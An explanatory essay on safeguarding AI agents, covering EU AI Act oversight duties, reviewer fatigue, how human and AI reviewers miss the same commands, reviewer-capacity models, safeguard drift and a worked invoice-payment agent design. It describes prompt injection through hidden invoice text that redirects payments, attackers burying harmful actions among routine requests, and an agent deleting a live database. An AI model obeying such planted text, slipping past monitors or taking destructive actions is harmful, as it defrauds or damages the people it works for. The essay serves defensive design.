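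Mitchell and colleagues propose two checks that they describe as new. The first tracks whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise. The second tracks whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires. Neither has been tested. They worry that developers may train agents on approvals from tired people, which would reward reassuring summaries over accurate ones. They also acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance.

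### What the law expects

Article 9(5) of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act puts design before human vigilance for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as is technically feasible. For risks that remain, it must add suitable mitigation and control measures. It must also give information and, where appropriate, training to the organizations that use the system. This order is close to the hierarchy of controls, although the Act does not use the hierarchy's five levels.

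Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. Awareness may not be enough, since participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study knew that the checks were incomplete and still accepted most of the silent defects.

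Article 26 also requires organizations using these systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. None of this requires a person to approve every action. Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks describe what overseers should be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can.

The Act entered into force in August 2024. It originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, so organizations need to check which dates are in force before planning around them. The high-risk rules would not normally cover an agent that tidies a decorator's inbox, but they could cover the same technology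 if an employer used it to rank applicants.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which is guidance and not a law, recommends that organizations set checkpoints for human approval, triggered by high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, or limits chosen by the user. This fits the evidence better than requiring approval for every action, because it saves attention for decisions where a mistake would matter most. But the owner won't be prompted if the software fails to recognize a trigger, for example by mistaking the deletion of a live table for routine cleaning.

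Some safety specialists would also relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. But a good record is useful evidence only about similar work, as Summer Yue found when she moved her agent from a test inbox to her real one.

### Who takes the blame?

A company can also put a person in charge of approvals mainly so that there is somebody to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

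Suppose the bicycle shop's owner has approved a hundred harmless commands, and then approves a long database command that she cannot read. If it deletes her customer records, the log will record that she approved it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that listing an agent's steps without helping people verify them creates an "illusion of accountability". Employees may have even less control than the owner. One person interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues used agents that another team had set up, and thought that team had probably chosen the model too.

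The objection is convincing against nominal review, but it does not follow that reviewers should have no responsibility. The developer who reads every line does so partly because colleagues will ask about the code. Nobody has measured how much holding reviewers responsible improves their review of agents' work, and fear of blame could also make them reject useful actions.

Holding people and companies responsible for what they control is fairer and more likely to prevent the next accident. At PocketOS, Crane controlled the token but only Railway could delay deletions, so blaming Crane alone would have left Railway's other customers exposed. An employer who sets a reviewer's deadlines and workload likewise shares responsibility for what the reviewer misses.

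Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits from approval and removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. A reviewer who will miss a target by rejecting a request is less free to reject it. An approval log would be fairer evidence if it recorded what the prompt displayed, how long the reviewer had to decide, and how many other requests they had answered that day.

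## How should safeguards be combined for one agent?

Most agents need more than one safeguard because even good safeguards miss things. A second safeguard helps only if it catches what the first missed. If the second safeguard is a person, that person has less attention left for other decisions.

### What a second safeguard adds

If two safeguards fail independently, the share of dangerous actions that gets past both is the product of their miss rates. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much independence matters, using ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they fail in exactly the same circumstances, they fail together 10% of the time, as often as one safeguard alone.

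Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers allows the same calculation for a person and an AI reviewer, because both judged the same planted commands.

| | AI reviewer blocked | AI reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Human approval would have raised the number of commands caught only from 937 to 943. The testers refused 13.6% of all the commands, so if their mistakes had been independent of the reviewer's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands the reviewer missed, instead of six.

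If the planted commands were all separate cases, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The most likely explanation is that some commands look harmless to both people and models. Tiredness affected only the testers, so it does not explain the overlap. But Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If a few repeated commands account for most of the misses, the overlap may be specific to those commands. The counts also don't measure how carefully people would read commands they knew a reviewer had already checked.

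The overlap explains only a small part of the disappointing result. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the reviewer's, the two together would have caught about 953 commands, or 90.5% instead of 89.6%. The bigger problem is that the testers caught so few commands overall. A person who independently caught 59.6% of the reviewer's misses, the rate at which Yan's participants blocked overreach, would have raised the total to about 95.5%.

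An AI reviewer works better when combined with fixed rules than with another AI reviewer. Chenglin Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested both combinations on 560 agent actions that a safeguard should block. The rules were 174 text patterns that flag matching commands, and the AI reviewers were general-purpose chat models.

| Pair | Miss rate of each alone | Expected joint miss rate if independent | Actual joint miss rate |
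|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

On their own, the rules were slightly worse than an AI judge, but they were much more useful as a second check. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety*, a guide to controlling coding agents, recommends having a different model review an agent's code because it is less likely to share the agent's blind spots. But changing models may not be enough. In Yang's tests, AI judges from different companies overlapped about as much as judges from the same company. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as models become more capable.

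A safeguard's accuracy when used alone can therefore be a poor guide to what it adds to a combination. When Yang extended the rules to cover cloud services, the rules' miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the AI judges would have caught every additional action the rules blocked. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the actions, yet for each group of three judges, it caught two or three actions that the group had failed to stop.

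These results come from actions written for testing, with no attacker trying to get around the rules. The developers had also tuned the rules on some of the same cases. On cloud and database tasks they had not written rules for, the miss rate was 53%. Yang found considerably more overlap between rules and judges on another team's collection of risky commands. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) still lists as an open question whether an agent's safeguards fail independently enough to provide real assurance.

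A judge's miss rate depends on how its referrals to a person are counted. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 actions for human review instead of allowing or blocking them. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. The lower figure is accurate only if the person always makes the right decision, and the testers seldom did.

### How many decisions can a person handle?

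Each extra request can make a person less likely to notice a problem in the next one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simple model of this effect:

`r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))`

Here `ℓ` is a request's position in the day's queue, and `C` is the person's capacity, the number of requests they can review before their attention starts to fall. The reliability, `r(ℓ)`, is the chance that they catch a dangerous action at that position. If the capacity is 25, the 50th request is 25 over capacity, so the reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5. It falls to 0.2 at the 65th request and stays there.

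Turan applied the formula to 125 coding-agent actions, chosen to include many hard cases. Rules and a language model gave each action a risk score. Actions below a set score ran immediately, and the rest went to the simulated reviewer. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that went through.

| Capacity | Safest share of actions to send to the person | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when the person sees everything |
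|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the simulated reviewer had a capacity of 25, reviewing all 125 actions was less safe than reviewing 80 of them. Harmless actions push dangerous ones further down the queue, where the reviewer is less reliable. Sending too few actions for review is also unsafe, because dangerous ones with low risk scores then run without review.

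Turan's study used a formula and had no actual reviewers. Turan chose the rate at which attention falls, and the finding that more review can be less safe follows largely from that choice. The formula also assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, which Turan acknowledges is optimistic. Anthropic's testers refused only about one in six dangerous commands even early in a session. With reviewers like that, shortening the queue cannot raise the refusal rate above about one in six, so the owner would first have to make the requests easier to judge. The formula leaves out rest breaks, which helped in Mackworth's experiments.

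The same simulation suggests that an attacker could hide a harmful action among many harmless requests, and that sending the person fewer routine actions makes this harder but not impossible.

The figures in the model show why the number of requests matters, but not how many a real person can handle. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a percentage is not an operating policy unless it comes with the expected number of cases sent to people. If an agent takes 4,000 actions a day, a reviewer that refers only 3% of them still leaves someone with 120 requests to answer.

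*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes responding to a flood of requests by either narrowing what the agent may do or requiring a second approver. Narrowing what the agent may do seems better, because a second approver doubles the number of human decisions when there are already too many.

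### How safeguards weaken over time

A combination of safeguards that works when the owner sets it up may stop working later. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined how an AI company might lose control of a coding agent that its own engineers use. They reconstructed a typical deployment from companies' public documents, then applied safety engineering methods for finding accidents in which no single part fails.

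People may intervene correctly but too late. The warning may sit in a queue, or the person who sees it may need someone else's permission to stop the agent. Carlucci and colleagues note that companies describe checking agents' sessions after the sessions end, so a warning about a piece of code can arrive after the code is in use. At PocketOS, even a warning one minute after the agent's request would have helped only with recovery.

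Ordinary decisions that seem reasonable at the time can also weaken safeguards. A team might grant an exception to finish an urgent job and never withdraw it. It might remove a monitoring rule that hasn't caught anything for months, or keep the same number of reviewers while the agent produces twice as much code. Carlucci and colleagues argue that the same pressure to work faster weakens all these safeguards together. Checks that once caught different problems may then miss the same ones.

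Replacing the model can suddenly create a gap in the safeguards, because the team adjusted its monitoring to the old model's habits. The agent's own output can also make later checks less independent. If the agent writes many of the project's tests, its mistakes become part of the standard for judging its later work. Similarly, reviewers who read the agent's explanation alongside its code may check whether the code matches the explanation instead of whether the code is right. Claude Code's AI reviewer never sees these explanations, but a human reviewer usually does.

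Carlucci and colleagues did not observe a company at work and have not confirmed that any of this happens in practice. Other evidence suggests that it does, but is incomplete. A growing share of Claude Code users have written rules to skip some prompts. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) examined 6,145 configuration files for AI agents and found that 58% had only one recorded version. The files may have been neglected, but about two-thirds were less than six months old, so many may not have needed changing yet.

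Permissions are a good place to start preventing this drift, because a single click can loosen them for months. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue, so software should not treat it as a request for a standing rule. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested permissions limited to a boundary, such as one folder, with the agent asking again before crossing it. The 16 participants chose "always allow" with a boundary 3.5 times as often as they chose the blanket version in the ordinary design. This suggests people will accept narrower permissions when software offers them, although the study was too small to show whether those permissions prevent harm.

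Carlucci and colleagues also suggest tracking the number and age of exceptions, the time between a warning and an intervention, and each reviewer's workload. An owner can check these on a fixed date, which takes set-up attention instead of relying on someone to notice a gradual change.

### Choosing from the top level down

The evidence on individual safeguards suggests choosing them in the order below. The steps follow the hierarchy of controls, with the AI reviewer placed above human approval for routine decisions. Nobody has tested them as a complete procedure.

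1. List the harms that matter, such as a payment to a thief or a lost customer table. For each one, estimate the blast radius, which is the most damage the agent could do with the access it has. Starting with specific harms also deals with the objection that a highly ranked safeguard may not suit the problem.
2. Remove every capability the job does not need. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a way to find them: run the same task repeatedly in a sandbox, taking away one permission each time, and see what the agent can still accomplish.
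3. Make the remaining actions easier to undo. Where possible, let software look for mistakes before the chance to undo them runs out.
4. Enforce limits in code on amounts, destinations and anything else that a rule can state exactly.
5. Give an AI reviewer the cases that need judgement, and tell it plainly what the agent may touch. Keep the enforced limits in place, so that a wrong approval has a limited cost.
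6. Send people the decisions that are still too important or too uncertain, and count them. If there are too many to read properly, go back to steps 2 to 4 before asking anyone to work faster.
7. Test the whole arrangement with known bad cases, and repeat the test when the model, the rules or the workload changes.

Official and commercial advice broadly agrees on when to involve people. In joint guidance on AI agents, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five other agencies recommend keeping human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. AWS reserves human review for decisions that need judgement, and even then treats it as a secondary control.

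*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge et al., 2026) describes a working system with similar defaults. Scientists use it to run large computations on shared machines with the help of coding agents. An agent can read files and edit the user's own project without asking. It needs approval to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, where a change could loosen its own permissions, and to submit any job to the shared machines. Job submission needs approval even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands. The developers will not let any of these actions run unattended until they have evidence that the agent performs them reliably without correction. The system's users have so far mostly been its developers and close collaborators, so it is evidence that such defaults are workable but not of how much harm they prevent.

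### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a small hotel group wants an agent to read suppliers' invoices from a shared mailbox and pay them. SAP's *Autonomous Finance* advertises a similar agent that processes payment requests from documents and emails and triggers the payments. The figures below are illustrative.

The group receives 200 invoices a day. Approving every payment at three minutes each would take one person ten hours, longer than a normal workday, so they would have to skim.

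The most serious harm is a payment to the wrong account. *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money*, by Eftsure, a company that sells protection against payment fraud, describes an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to change a supplier's bank details. Alhindi's experiment showed that a planted note can do this in a simulated payment system. The group therefore removes the agent's ability to add suppliers or change their details. A planted instruction can still mislead the agent, but the money goes to the account already on file.

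Staff handle those changes instead. Two employees approve each change after calling the supplier on a number they already have, because a number in the email could belong to the thief. ProcureDesk, which sells purchasing software, also recommends that people handle new suppliers and changes of bank details, however capable the agent is.

The agent schedules payments for the next morning instead of sending them at once, so that mistakes are easier to undo. Overnight, a program checks the batch for duplicates and cancels any it finds. The delay would be much less useful if it relied on an employee remembering to check the batch before going home.

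Code then compares each invoice with the order and the delivery record. It lets the agent pay up to £2,000 if all three match and the bank account is the one on file. The agent pays from a separate account that never holds more than £80,000. The bank refuses any payment that exceeds the balance, so this limit still works if the group's own software has a fault.

Suppose 170 of the 200 invoices pass these checks, ten match but exceed £2,000, and 20 do not match. An AI reviewer looks at the 20 that do not match. It can approve a price difference of up to £50, for example when a fish supplier charges by exact weight, but it must refer larger differences and missing deliveries to a person. It approves 14 and refers six. If all 14 approvals were wrong, the group would overpay by at most £700 that day.

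| Reason for a human decision | Cases per day | Approvals per day |
|---|---|---|
| New supplier or changed bank details, with two people approving | 2 | 4 |
| Matching invoice above £2,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Mismatch that the AI reviewer referred | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 18 | 20 |

At three minutes each, 20 approvals take an hour. The employees now have time to read each request, which should show why it needs a decision, such as "the invoice lists 40 towels, but the hotel received 30". They could still make bad decisions, as Yan's participants did when they approved a good deal of overreach with about as many prompts. No study has established a safe number of approvals per day.

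The matching code, the agent and the AI reviewer all rely on the supplier's record, so if staff enter a thief's bank account there, later payments can pass every check. Another AI reviewer would not help, because it would rely on the same wrong account number. The two-person check is therefore the most important human decision in the process, although it accounts for only four of the 20 approvals.

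The group also has to watch for changes in the workload. If the number of invoices doubles and the share needing approval stays the same, staff will have 40 approvals a day. A manager might then raise the £2,000 limit to save time, which would also raise the cost of each mistake. The group could instead decide in advance that after 30 approvals in a day, further invoices wait until the next day or another trained employee helps.

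To test the arrangement, as Reid and colleagues recommend, the hotel group could add a few false invoices each month, with payment disabled, including some that the code and the AI reviewer should stop before a person sees them. If staff approve the false invoices that reach them, giving staff more cases to check would probably make things worse. The group should instead look at what the missed invoices had in common and, if a rule can describe it, add that rule to the matching code.
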